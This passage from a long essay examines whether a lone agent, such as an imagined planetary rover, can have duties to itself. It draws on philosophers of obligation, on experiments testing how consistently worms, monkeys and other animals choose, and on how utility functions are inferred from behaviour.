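2. If B has a right against A, then B can give it up and release A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

If A and B are the same person, the first two steps imply that she can release herself and the third implies that she can't. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself. His argument doesn't apply to duties that are merely about oneself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, you promise a friend to stop wearing tacky hats. The duty concerns what you put on your own head, but you owe it to your friend. If a lone agent owes a duty to any agent, it must owe it to itself, because there is no one else.

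Singer thought that when people say they owe it to themselves to do something, they mean they are entitled to do it and would be foolish not to. On this reading, "the rover owes it to itself to charge its battery" is only an emphatic way of saying it had better charge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if such talk were only emphasis, people would be equally happy to talk of having rights against themselves, and they aren't.

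Step 3 long predates Singer. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a sovereign isn't subject to the law, because he can repeal any law that troubles him, and "he is free, that can be free when he will". Kant also saw that the power of release made duties to oneself look contradictory.

Many of Kant's followers reject step 1 or step 2. They distinguish duties that someone can enforce, such as paying a debt, from duties to care about the right things for the right reasons. Unlike a lender, who can cancel a debt, your neighbours can't release you from a duty to love them, because the duty rests on the fact that they matter, and they can't stop mattering at will. On this view, duties to oneself are of the second kind. Muñoz objects that a duty nobody can enforce or waive is more like advice about what to value.

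Daniel Kading argued against step 2 with an example. If A promises B to do something after B dies, A still has that duty once B is dead, even though B can no longer release A. The rover's engineers are also dead and can't release it, but Kading's example doesn't show that the rover has a duty to them, because it never promised them anything.

Paul Schofield's reply, developed in a 2015 paper and a 2021 book, also challenges step 2. He accepts that a duty couldn't bind you if you could waive it now, but argues that you can't now waive some duties to yourself. A smoker enjoys her cigarettes today, but in twenty years she may be ill, and from that later perspective she could legitimately demand that she stop today. She can't release herself from the duty today because she doesn't yet occupy that later perspective.

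Muñoz thinks this would forbid too much. Someone who has his wisdom teeth out spends an unpleasant hour in the chair to avoid worse pain later. If he can't consent beforehand on behalf of his future self in the chair, he apparently wrongs himself by agreeing to the operation. Schaab adds that a release given by the future self would come too late, because by then the person would already have done what the duty forbade.

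The rover could have conflicting perspectives too, depending on how it discounts the future. Suppose it can collect four crystals on day 10 or wait and collect five on day 11. If it multiplies a crystal's value by 0.9 for each day of delay, then on day 10 the four are worth 4 and the five are worth 4.5, so it waits, as it would have planned to on day 0. Suppose instead that it divides a crystal's value by one plus the number of days of delay. On day 0 the four are worth 4/11 (about 0.36) and the five are worth 5/12 (about 0.42), so it plans to wait. On day 10 the four are worth 4 and the five only 2.5, so it takes the four.

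This rover's plan on day 0 conflicts with its choice on day 10. But for Schofield, a duty also requires that one perspective can make a legitimate demand on the other. The controller only recalculates the values each day, and neither calculation is a demand.

Schofield also thinks that a person in one role can make demands on herself in another role at the same time, as when a philosopher who plays chess must choose between grading papers and going to the chess club. Baehni (2023), in *Review of Schofield (2021)*, asks what this implies for an artist who lives only for her art, or a monk who is perfectly content with his devotions. Such people seem to have no second perspective, so they would apparently owe themselves nothing. This seems to apply even more strongly to the rover, because it has one consistent utility function.

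Muñoz rejects step 3. He uses G. A. Cohen's reply to Hobbes, which is that a law binds even a sovereign who can repeal it, until he does repeal it. To show that this is consistent, he imagines a law against birthday cakes that lets people petition for an exception. You haven't petitioned, so you may not bake. You may petition, and if you did, you would then be permitted to bake. So an act can be one that you may make permissible without being permissible already. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, this is a counterexample to the axiom

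◊◊p → ◊p

where ◊p means that p is permissible.

He accepts, however, that a duty you can waive this easily gives you no reason to comply. He compares it to a promise to drive a friend home from the airport, when the friend would gladly release you from it if you phoned. The promise gives you a reason not to leave your friend stranded without calling, but no reason to make the drive when you could call instead.

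Schaab thinks this concedes too much. In his example, a painter, Francis, destroys his masterpiece because his brother has ridiculed it, and then blames himself. If destroying the painting released Francis from his duty to keep it, so that the duty never gave him a reason to spare it, it's hard to see what he could blame himself for.

Schaab also rejects step 3, but he makes release harder. On his view, a man who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper can't release himself just because he wants to play video games, since he doesn't have that desire as a philosopher. Yuliya Kanygina requires a release to be autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example of a diabetic who craves cake and tells herself that a piece or two will do no harm. The diabetic knows the risks but isn't taking them seriously, so she hasn't released herself from the duty to look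 after her health.

Singer gave little support for step 3, and Cohen's point about the sovereign is a good reason to doubt it. But all of these replies are about people, who can make demands of themselves and feel guilty when they don't meet them. A person who had lived alone since birth might be able to do both. It doesn't follow that an agent has duties to itself just because it has a utility function.

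### Kant and Korsgaard

Kant's own solution, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), was to consider a person both as a rational being who gives the law and as a natural being with inclinations who has to obey it. He also argued that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all, because I can recognise a duty to you only if my own reason binds me to it. If so, a rational being with no one else to consider would still have duties. He thought duties to oneself ruled out even giving away a tooth for transplant, which he called a way of "partially murdering oneself" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

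Jens Timmermann points out in *Kantian duties to the self explained and defended* that neglecting one's long-term health is imprudent, but imprudence alone doesn't violate morality, and looking after one's long-term interests isn't enough to make someone virtuous. A Kantian duty to oneself is therefore more than advice about how to be happy or a strong preference about one's own future. By the same reasoning, nothing in the rover's utilities could give it such a duty.

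Christine Korsgaard developed Kant's idea in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that people can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, and that they need a principle for choosing among their desires to answer. DeMatteo's *Practical Identity and Practical Principles* (2019) describes the self in Korsgaard's account as something people have to construct, because they must unify their desires to act as agents. A lone person with conflicting desires would also need to unify them, so on Korsgaard's view the norms that come with agency would apply to that person too.

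The rover, by contrast, could remove a cycle from its preferences without asking whether it had a reason to drive anywhere. Korsgaard thinks obligation comes from asking this question, and an agent can have coherent preferences without asking it.

Korsgaard also argued, in the same book, that reasons can't be private, which seems to count against a lone agent having obligations. She relied on Wittgenstein's argument that there couldn't be a language that only one person could understand. If someone calls your name, you can't hear it as mere noise, and you have to stop or deliberately ignore it. She thought we can't treat other people's reasons as mere noise either. If you are tormenting a stranger and he asks how you would like it, you realise you would object in his place, and you have to count his objection as a reason for you.

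If Korsgaard's argument shows only that others must be able to share an agent's reasons, a lone agent can still have reasons, just as a diary can be readable even if nobody reads it. If it shows that others must actually share them, her position is close to the view that isolated individuals can't generate norms. The first, weaker conclusion fits her book better. She wrote that it takes two to make a reason, but she meant the thinking self and the acting self within one person.

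*Kant under the Bodhi Tree* (Schafer 2024) discusses the complaint that Kantian ethics is too individualistic to account for the social side of moral norms. Even if this individualism is a fault in a theory of human morality, it doesn't show that a lone rational being would have no duties.

Language may matter more than company on this account. If Bermúdez was right that thinking about one's own thoughts requires language, a creature without language can't step back from its desires, so a wolf has no obligations even though it lives in a pack. A machine that inspects its own stored sentences is a harder case. It could flag a goal that is inconsistent with its others, but it's unclear whether it could judge that it had no good reason to pursue a consistent one.

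### The instrumental requirement

We often say that someone ought to do something without meaning that she owes it to anybody. If the rover plans to visit the ridge and can't get there without charging its battery, it ought to charge. This follows from the instrumental requirement to take the means to one's ends or give up the ends.

If agents ought to take the means to whatever ends they have, a would-be poisoner ought to buy poison. The philosopher John Broome avoids this conclusion by applying the "ought" to the combination of end and means, so that agents ought not to have an end without taking the means to it. The poisoner can then comply by giving up the murder, and the rover by cancelling its trip.

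In a 1997 paper on instrumental reason, Korsgaard argued that an agent can be subject to a requirement only if it could fail to meet it. But if we infer the rover's ends only from its behaviour, it can never fail to take the means to them. If it set off with half a charge and stopped partway to the ridge, we could say that it preferred stopping there to charging first.

A rover with a utility function can fail to do what its own goal requires. Its controller might select a ridge as its destination, calculate that the trip needs 80% charge, and then send the rover off at 50% because it didn't check the battery. The rover's own records would show the goal and a necessary step it hadn't taken, so we could identify the mistake without mentioning any other agent.

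### Horty's definition of "ought"

In *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), John Horty used dominance to define what an agent ought to do. One act dominates another if its results are at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. When there are finitely many acts, an agent ought to see to it that something happens if every undominated act guarantees it.

Suppose the rover can take a left-hand route, L, or a right-hand route, R, and the number of crystals it collects may depend on the weather:

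| | Storm | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| First case: L | 7 | 7 |
| First case: R | 4 | 0 |
| Second case: L | 7 | 0 |
| Second case: R | 4 | 4 |

In the first case, L is better in both kinds of weather, so the rover ought to take L. In the second case, L is better in a storm and R is better in a calm, so neither dominates and neither is required. If the rover could also stay where it was and collect nothing, both L and R would dominate staying. The rover then ought to take one of the two routes, though neither route in particular is required.

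The second case resembles a gambling problem that Horty used against an older analysis, on which an agent ought to do whatever it does in the best possible course of events. The best course of events here is L in a storm, so on that analysis the rover ought to do L even if storms come once a century. Horty's definition avoids this result but gives no guidance on whether to do L or R. We can use expected utility to choose between them if we know the chance of a storm, but dominance requires only the order of the outcomes, so we could apply it without knowing how the rover ranks gambles.

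Horty used other agents' possible choices as the states of the world. The rover has no other agents to consider, so the weather has to supply the states instead. Without states, we would have to compare every result of L with every result of R. If L yielded seven crystals in a storm and three in a calm, while R yielded six and two, L would be better in either weather but wouldn't dominate R, because three is less than six. Using the weather is reasonable if it doesn't depend on the rover's route.

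### Criticism and changing the goal

If the rover does R in the first case, we can criticise its choice as we might criticise a chess move. But if the values in the table are the rover's own utilities, "it ought to do L" only means that L gives it more of what it prefers in any weather. The rover could cancel this requirement by changing its goal. If it came to prefer fewer crystals, it ought to do R.

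Horty's definition would also work with values that don't depend on the rover's preferences, such as the welfare of everyone its actions affect. The rover couldn't then cancel the requirement by changing its goal, but someone would have to explain why those values bind it, because dominance only identifies which acts serve them best.

The instrumental requirement is harder to cancel. If the rover gives up its trip to the ridge, it no longer has to charge for the trip, but it still has to take the means to whatever end it adopts next. This is the best candidate for a requirement that binds a lone agent whatever it wants. A rover that breaks it can be criticized by the standard of its own ends. Still, the rover wrongs nobody by setting off without enough charge, and most people would call this a mistake rather than a breach of duty. Niko Kolodny has also questioned whether people have any reason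 to be rational in this way beyond their reasons for particular acts.

A duty to oneself would be harder to escape than a goal. Muñoz points out that a person can't get rid of a duty just by no longer wanting to comply. She has to release herself from it, as the sovereign has to repeal a law even if he has lost interest in it. But if the rover's controller replaces crystals with pebbles in its utility function, no requirement remains for the rover to release itself from.

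The rover would usually have a reason not to switch its goal from crystals to pebbles, because it would then make fewer crystals, which is worse by its present utility function. It may therefore keep its goal as steadily as a conscientious person keeps a promise, but it does so because changing the goal scores badly. If its engineer were alive and found it collecting pebbles, she would have good reason to repair it. On Darwall's account, though, she would have no grounds to blame it, since it could never have understood her complaint.

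## How consistently creatures without language choose

We can assume the rover is as coherent as we like, but only experiments can show how consistently real agents without language choose. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (Katzen, Chung et al., 2023) reports experiments on a roundworm with only 302 neurons.

### A worm on a budget

The worm eats bacteria, and the experimenters offered it two kinds, one of which makes worms grow faster. A vacuum clamp held each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid, one carrying the better food and the other the poorer, but left its head free to swing between them. The worm swallows by contracting its throat, and electrodes recorded every contraction, or pump, for twelve minutes.

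Pumps served as money in the experiment. The experimenters assumed that each pump takes in about the same volume of liquid, so doubling the density of a food doubled the amount a worm got per pump and halved the food's price in pumps. They didn't have to set a budget, because a worm can't make the same pump in both streams. Suppose the poorer food has a density of 1, the better food has a density of 0.5, and a worm makes 60% of its pumps in the better food. The worm then eats 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 units of the better food and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 units of the poorer.

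The experimenters used seven combinations of densities, with about fifteen worms on each, and worked out the average amounts the worms ate. They looked for GARP violations, such as the conflict between the rover's two days of making clear and cloudy crystals. They found none, either in worms that had spent a day learning about both foods or in worms that hadn't. The worms preferred the better food when the two were equally dense, but made most of their pumps in the poorer one when the better food was thin enough.

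The test was easy to pass, though, because there were only seven budgets and they were unevenly spaced. A worm that divided its pumps at random would have passed 87% of the time. Katzen and colleagues therefore used their data to predict how worms would choose on a set of eleven budgets that a random chooser would pass only 6% of the time. They estimated that worms would pass at least 98% of the time, but they didn't run that experiment. Each worm also faced only one combination of densities, so the result describes the average worm, whose choices could be consistent even if individual worms' choices weren't.

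The estimate is high because the worms made a larger share of their pumps in the better food the denser that food was relative to the poorer one. Katzen and colleagues proved that any animal with this pattern satisfies GARP when there are two foods. Two budgets can produce a violation only if the animal eats more of the better food under the budget where it is relatively less dense, and an animal with this pattern always eats less of it there.

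They also fitted a utility function that economists often use for human consumers:

U = [βx^ρ + (1 − β)y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here x and y are the amounts of the better and poorer food, β is the weight given to the better food, and ρ reflects how easily one food can replace the other. If ρ were 1, a unit of one food would always be worth the same amount of the other, and a worm would usually do best by making all its pumps in one stream. The worms ate some of both foods, and the function fitted their choices closely with ρ below 1. Training increased both β and ρ.

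Everyone Kurtz-David and colleagues tested violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), but each person faced 108 budgets and so had far more opportunities to violate it than the worms did. The results therefore don't show that worms are more consistent than people.

### Budgets and gambles for other animals

John Kagel, Raymond Battalio and their colleagues began running budget experiments on rats in the 1970s. In one, a rat had a daily allowance of lever presses to spend on root beer and Tom Collins mix. The experimenters raised the price of one drink and lowered the price of the other by changing how much a press delivered, then adjusted the allowance so that the rat could still afford exactly what it had been drinking. The rats bought more of the drink that had become cheaper. Buying more of the other drink would have violated GARP, because a rat could have afforded that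 new combination at the old prices with presses to spare. The group also ran budget experiments on pigeons, with broadly similar results.

In a 2006 experiment, Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos gave capuchin monkeys metal tokens to trade for food. When they lowered the price of one food and adjusted the monkeys' budgets in the same way, the monkeys bought more of it. *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* (2014) describes a simpler test with two "brands" of food. None of the seven capuchins tested had a significant preference between the brands at first. After one brand became cheaper, every monkey chose it more often, six of them at least 94% of the time and the seventh 70%.

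Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, studied how macaques trade one good for another. The monkeys chose between pairs of bundles, each containing set amounts of the same two juices. The experimenters varied one amount until a monkey chose each bundle half the time, which they took as indifference. One monkey, for example, gave up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant juice for 0.3 ml of grape juice. The experimenters joined 545 such points into 30 indifference curves, which are lines connecting bundles that a monkey values equally. The monkeys preferred bundles on higher curves, even when those bundles contained less of one of the juices.

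Macaques can also show their preferences among gambles, as we imagined the rover doing with its hazy basin. For *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (2021), Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues trained four macaques for several months to read gambles from a screen. For two of the monkeys, the height of a bar showed the amount of juice and its width showed the probability of getting it. The experimenters then offered a choice between a middling reward and a gamble that would give either a better reward or a worse one. They raised the chance of the better reward until the monkey switched to the gamble.

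All four macaques switched their choices as the continuity axiom requires. A monkey that always went for the largest possible reward, and considered probability only to break ties, would never have switched. Its preferences would contain no cycles, but they would violate the axiom, and no set of finite utilities would fit its choices among gambles.

Monkeys did less well with the independence axiom, under which mixing two gambles with the same third one shouldn't change which an agent prefers. *Risky choice* (2022) describes thousands of choices by three macaques. The monkeys seldom reversed a preference outright, but mixing often changed how strongly they preferred one gamble, as if they had chosen it 80% of the time before and 60% after. A model in which monkeys give too much or too little weight to some probabilities fitted their choices better than expected utility did. Humans make similar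 errors, and *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) found that the two species made comparable choices when tested on this axiom.

### Cycles and decoys

Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017), in *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, found that male fruit flies ranked females from different inbred lines in a single order, with no cycles. The males' choices also helped them produce more offspring. Katzen and colleagues point out that this consistency is weaker than the kind GARP requires, because a choice between two mates involves no amounts or prices.

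Some other animals do choose in cycles. In 1994 the biologist Sharoni Shafir reported an experiment in which honeybees chose between artificial flowers. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes the flowers as ranging from A, which was short and held a weak sugar solution, to D, which was long and held a strong one. Some bees tended to choose A over B, B over C and C over D, but D over A. Most of the bees were transitive on the whole, according to *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (Yamada, 2017).

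Thomas Waite found a similar failure in grey jays, which store food. He put raisins inside tubes so that a jay had to go further in, at greater apparent risk, to get more of them. The birds preferred one raisin near the entrance to two further in, and preferred those two to three further in still, but they didn't prefer the one raisin to the three.

A simple rule can produce such a cycle. Suppose the rover goes to the nearer of two sites unless the farther one offers at least five more crystals. Three sites, from nearest to farthest, yield four, seven and ten crystals. The rover prefers four crystals to seven and seven to ten, because three extra crystals are too few, but it prefers ten to four, because the difference is six. The rule saves the controller from working out how many crystals a kilometre is worth, and if the rover never has to choose between the nearest and farthest sites, the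 cycle may go unnoticed.

A decoy is an option that is worse than the others but changes the agent's choice between them. Adding one shouldn't change the choices of an agent with fixed utilities. In 2011 the biologists Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested a slime mould, a single giant cell with no neurons. They offered it foods that varied in quality and in exposure to light, which slime moulds avoid. Its choices between pairs of foods formed a consistent ranking, but adding a third food could change its preference between the other two. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* (2024) cites reports of decoy effects in starlings, hummingbirds, honeybees and dogs.

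In most of these cases the animal has to weigh two features of the options against each other, such as food and danger. When options differ in only one respect, slime moulds consistently choose the better one, according to *Thoughts from the forest floor* (2023), a review of research on their behaviour. But the worms and macaques chose fairly consistently despite trade-offs. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that colonies of house-hunting ants also resist decoys in some situations.

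Animals' choices can also depend on how an experimenter presents the options. In another part of their 2006 study, Chen and his colleagues had capuchins buy apple from two sellers, who each gave one piece half the time and two pieces the other half. One seller showed the monkey a single piece and sometimes added another, while the other showed it two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys chose the seller who added pieces about 71% of the time. The experiment resembles the disease problem that Tversky and Kahneman gave people, but it used no verbal description. The rover could make the same mistake as the capuchins if its controller compared each result with what its camera first showed.

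### Changes in hunger

Some apparent inconsistencies may only show that an animal's needs have changed. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, give the example of someone who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences are not cyclic, because she is less hungry at the end than at the beginning. An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to learn about them by trial, often by eating. Adding a decoy can therefore change how well fed the animal is when it chooses.

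To test this idea, experimenters gave starlings a choice between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal sooner. They first varied how much extra food the birds received, and the birds' preference for the larger meal was weaker when they got more extra food. The experimenters then added a third option, which was one of two poor-value decoys that supplied different amounts of food overall. In a group of six birds, the preference for the larger meal again tended to be weaker with the decoy that supplied more food, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In another group of six, the experimenters used extra food to make up the difference in food between the decoys, and the effect disappeared.

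This is good evidence that the effects of hunger can look like irrationality, though an experiment with only six birds could have missed a small effect of the decoys themselves. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger may also explain another of Waite's experiments on grey jays. Some birds first chose between one raisin and three, while others chose between one raisin and one. Later, when all of them could take more raisins at greater risk, the second group was more willing to do so. Waite attributed the difference to the earlier choices, but the first group had already collected about 62 raisins each and the second only about 25, so the second group may have taken more risks because it needed the food more.

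Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animals' choices. An observer who could cite hunger whenever two choices conflicted could explain away any record, so experimenters have to test that explanation by controlling what the animals eat. Similarly, the rover might prefer the ridge to the crater when its battery is full and the reverse when it is low. A utility function that depends on both crystals and charge would fit these choices, but we should check that the rover's preference does vary with its charge.

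Yamada found that marmosets chose more consistently when they were hungry. Six marmosets chose between pairs of foods from a set of five when they were sated, moderately fed or hungry. Yamada counted how often three foods formed a cycle, in which a monkey preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If the monkeys had chosen at random, a quarter of the triples would have been cyclic, because two of the eight possible results for three pairs are cycles. About 16% were cyclic when the monkeys were sated and 5% when they were hungry. The figure for hungry monkeys is close to the 4% found in an earlier study of people.

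The monkeys' overall rankings of the foods didn't change significantly with hunger. Yamada could have missed small changes, because each monkey made only 20 choices in each condition. But the hungry monkeys clearly chose the foods they usually preferred more reliably. A well-fed monkey loses little by taking the wrong piece of food, and may not try as hard to avoid that mistake. If so, an experiment on animals that don't much care about the reward will underestimate how consistent they can be.

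### Noise and brain damage

Kurtz-David and colleagues think that much human inconsistency comes from noise in how the brain computes value. In their brain scans, activity in several regions rose with both the value of what people chose and how inconsistent the choice was. This fits their explanation, but the correlation can't show that noise in those regions caused the inconsistency.

Studies of people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, offer more direct evidence. Such damage doesn't normally take away speech. In 2011 Nathalie Camille and colleagues gave people with this damage a GARP test with eleven budgets, and found that they violated GARP more often than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe. If people can lose some of their consistency in choosing while keeping language, then language doesn't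 guarantee consistent choice.

It is less clear what these people lose. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) point out that someone might make cyclic choices because her preferences are cyclic, or because she follows a ranking that varies from one choice to the next. We can distinguish these explanations by repeating each choice many times. In any ranking of A, B and C, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true. So if every choice follows some ranking, the frequencies of these three results can't add up to more than 200%. Varying rankings could therefore produce each result 60% of the time, for a total of 180%, but not 90% of the time, for a total of 270%.

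Yu and colleagues used a full version of this test on 13 people with ventromedial damage, who chose between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles, making each choice 15 times. None showed significant violations for any kind of item, though one person with other frontal damage and four healthy people did. In a separate set of choices, each made only once, people with ventromedial damage produced about 10% of the possible cycles, compared with 6% for healthy people. Yu and colleagues concluded that the damage makes preferences more variable without making them cyclic.

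Their test shows that each choice could have followed some ranking, but it doesn't show that a single ranking lay behind all of them. People whose rankings vary a lot can pass it, even though one utility function may describe them badly. The same problem affects the animal experiments. When an experimenter sees each choice only once or twice, as Yamada did, a count of cycles can't show whether an animal's preferences are cyclic or noisy.

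### People without language, and language models

In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. The men had great difficulty understanding sentences whose meaning depends on grammar, such as those about who chased whom, but they could do arithmetic in which the order of the numbers or the position of brackets changed the answer. The experiment shows at most that an adult can go on reasoning without much grammar, because the men had spoken normally for most of their lives and their preferences weren't tested.

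Some deaf people reach adulthood without learning either a spoken language or a conventional sign language. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues studied four such adults in Nicaragua in 2011. They communicated with their own gestures, held jobs and earned money, but they couldn't reliably match the number of objects in two sets when there were more than three. This suggests that language helps people think about exact numbers. The study tested their grasp of number, not their preferences, so it doesn't show how consistently they choose. They had also lived among other people all their lives, so they aren't examples of lone agents. The worms are closer, since each chose alone, but they too grew up on plates with other worms.

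Large language models, by contrast, have plenty of language, but researchers disagree about whether their preferences are coherent. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, and fitted utility functions that allow for some randomness. They found that the functions fitted more capable models better and that those models had fewer cycles in their preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was more sceptical. It found that the cultural values models expressed varied a great deal with the format of the questions.

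Both findings could be right, because a model could be consistent when every question has the same format and still answer differently in another format, much as people did in the disease experiment. A forced choice between two answers also can't reveal a gap in a model's preferences, although Thornley's test of slightly improving one option might.

### Consistent choice and held utility

Katzen and colleagues distinguish consistent choice from reasoning. An agent can satisfy GARP without reasoning. Their proof shows that, to satisfy it, the worm only has to keep its head in the denser or better stream for longer, by an amount that increases with the difference between the streams. It wouldn't have to assign a value to any bundle. In this respect it could be like the rover that runs on a table of responses. An observer can ascribe a utility function to that rover even though the rover doesn't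 hold one.

The researchers also looked for a signal of value inside the worm. They recorded from a sensory neuron called AWC while the two foods alternated every two seconds at each of the seven combinations of densities. The neuron's activity didn't track the utility of what the worms chose, their preference for the better food or any other measure of value the researchers tried. It was highest when the two foods were about equally dense. The worm has twelve pairs of neurons that respond to food, so a signal of value could exist elsewhere.

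The shape of the worm's utility function may not reflect what the worm wants. The function implies that the worms like a mixture of foods, but a worm constantly swings its head from side to side and may be unable to stay in one stream. Trained worms did make nearly all their pumps in the better food at one combination of densities, so their anatomy doesn't fully explain the mixing. Katzen and colleagues found that the worms weren't maximising the total amount of food or the amount of the better food, but they couldn't say what the worms were maximising.

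The evidence for held utility is stronger in macaques. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues recorded from 694 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain just above the eyes. Some of these neurons responded about equally to different bundles of two juices on the same indifference curve, and more strongly to bundles on higher curves. This held even when the preferred bundle contained less of one juice, so the responses didn't just reflect the amount of that juice. Other neurons responded to the two juices separately. A brain that combines two juices into a single value and compares bundles by that value would need signals like these.

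However, a signal can follow an agent's utilities without affecting its choices, like the daily reward that a rover stores in memory and never uses. The people with ventromedial damage made noisier choices than other people, which gives some reason to think that value signals in the frontal lobe do affect choice. But their choices still fitted transitive rankings, so the absence of lasting cycles in human preferences doesn't seem to depend on that region alone.

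Davidson could accept all of this and still ask what exactly the macaque prefers. Presumably, a neuron that responds to blackcurrant juice would respond the same way to a perfect imitation, and the macaque would choose the imitation just as often.

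## Whether behaviour picks out one utility function

The utility functions that researchers fitted to worms and macaques are probably not the only ones that fit the animals' behaviour. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem determines an agent's utilities, apart from the choice of zero point and unit, but only after an observer has decided what the outcomes are, how likely the agent thinks each one is, and whether the agent reliably chooses what it prefers. If any of these assumptions changes, the same behaviour may fit a very different function.

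### Functions that fit anything

Suppose glare sends the rover from ridge to dune to crater and back to the ridge, week after week. No utility function over sites fits this cycle, but we can easily write one over whole histories that does. It gives 1 to the exact sequence of drives the rover made and 0 to every other, so the rover's drives maximise it.

A more general version comes from Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. If we know what an agent would do in every situation, we can define

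U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent then scores 1 at every step, and an agent that behaved differently would score less. The same method works for McCarthy's thermostat. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't rule this method out, because most of them are about lotteries. When no chance is involved, they require little more than transitivity, and an observer who has seen an agent bring about one history can always put that history at the top of a transitive ranking.

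Shah concluded that coherence alone doesn't show that an agent pursues goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that coherence still pushes agents toward pursuing goals, because an agent with conflicting preferences about results has a reason to make them consistent. Her argument applies to agents that already care about results, but an observer of the rover is still trying to find out whether the rover does.

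The claim that the rover maximises a utility function is more informative if we limit what the function can depend on. If it can depend only on the site and the remaining charge, and more charge is never worse, no function can explain why the rover uses charge to drive in a circle. Such a limit also makes prediction possible. A function over sites that fits a hundred days of choices will predict the next one, whereas we can fill in Shah's function only after we know what the rover will do. The GARP test on worms relied on a similar limit, the assumption that only the amounts of the two foods mattered. If the worms' utility could also have depended on the date, any record of their choices would have passed the test.

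Someone still has to choose a limit on how finely to distinguish outcomes, and the right choice isn't always obvious. The philosopher John Broome described a man called Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. Given a choice between home and the mountains, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences are cyclic if staying at home is the same outcome whichever trip he turns down, but they needn't be if turning down mountaineering makes it a different outcome. Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

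That rule is hard to apply to the rover, which may have no reasons for its preferences. We could instead count two outcomes as different only if the rover's controller can tell them apart. This test would rule out a preference for crystals made on even-numbered days only if the rover had no clock. It therefore removes only some of the strange functions.

### Separating belief from utility

Even when we know what the outcomes are, different combinations of beliefs and utilities can produce the same choices, as in the Bolker–Jeffrey framework. Suppose again that the rover's left-hand route yields seven crystals in a storm and none in a calm, while the right-hand route yields four in either. One rover thinks storm and calm equally likely and values every crystal at 1. Another gives a storm a probability of 80%, and values a crystal at 0.625 in a storm and 2.5 in a calm.

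| | First rover's expected utility | Second rover's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 | 0.8 × 0.625 × 7 = 3.5 |
| Right | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 | 0.8 × 0.625 × 4 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 4 = 4 |

Both rovers go right. They will also make the same choice between any other pair of routes, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, and only these products affect the choice. Their choices would still match if both had a barometer, because a falling reading would multiply each rover's odds of a storm by the same factor.

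The weather won't serve as the even-chance event in Ramsey's method for the second rover, because it affects what a crystal is worth. The way a flat pebble lands might. Ramsey also described outcomes completely, so that "ten crystals in a storm" and "ten crystals in a calm" are separate outcomes with separate utilities. Using gambles on the pebble, an observer could find that these are worth 6.25 and 25 to the second rover. If the rover is indifferent between getting x for certain and getting y in a storm and z in a calm, then

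probability of a storm = [u(x) − u(z)] / [u(y) − u(z)]

Let y be ten crystals in a storm, worth 6.25, and let z be no crystals in a calm, worth 0. The second rover will be indifferent when x is worth 5, and 5/6.25 gives the correct 80%. But to measure those utilities, the observer needs gambles in which the pebble determines whether there is a storm. An engineer could arrange this in a simulation, but an observer on the planet can't make the weather depend on a pebble.

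Savage avoided such gambles in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, an agent chooses among acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. To find out which of two events an agent thinks more likely, we offer it the same prize on either event and see which bet it prefers. His axioms require that the answer doesn't depend on the prize, and that the agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state. If an agent satisfies all the axioms, a single set of probabilities represents its beliefs, provided each outcome has the same utility in every state.

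The argument depends heavily on that last assumption, which choices among acts can't test. The second rover ranks ten crystals above four in any weather, and is indifferent to whether its prize depends on a storm or a calm. Savage's method would therefore ascribe to it the first rover's belief that storm and calm are equally likely.

People can have utilities that depend on the state too. In a letter to Savage in 1971, Aumann imagined a man whose wife has an even chance of surviving an operation. He would rather bet on her survival than on a coin landing heads, because money would mean little to him if she died. Someone using Savage's method would wrongly conclude that he thinks she is more likely to survive than the coin is to land heads.

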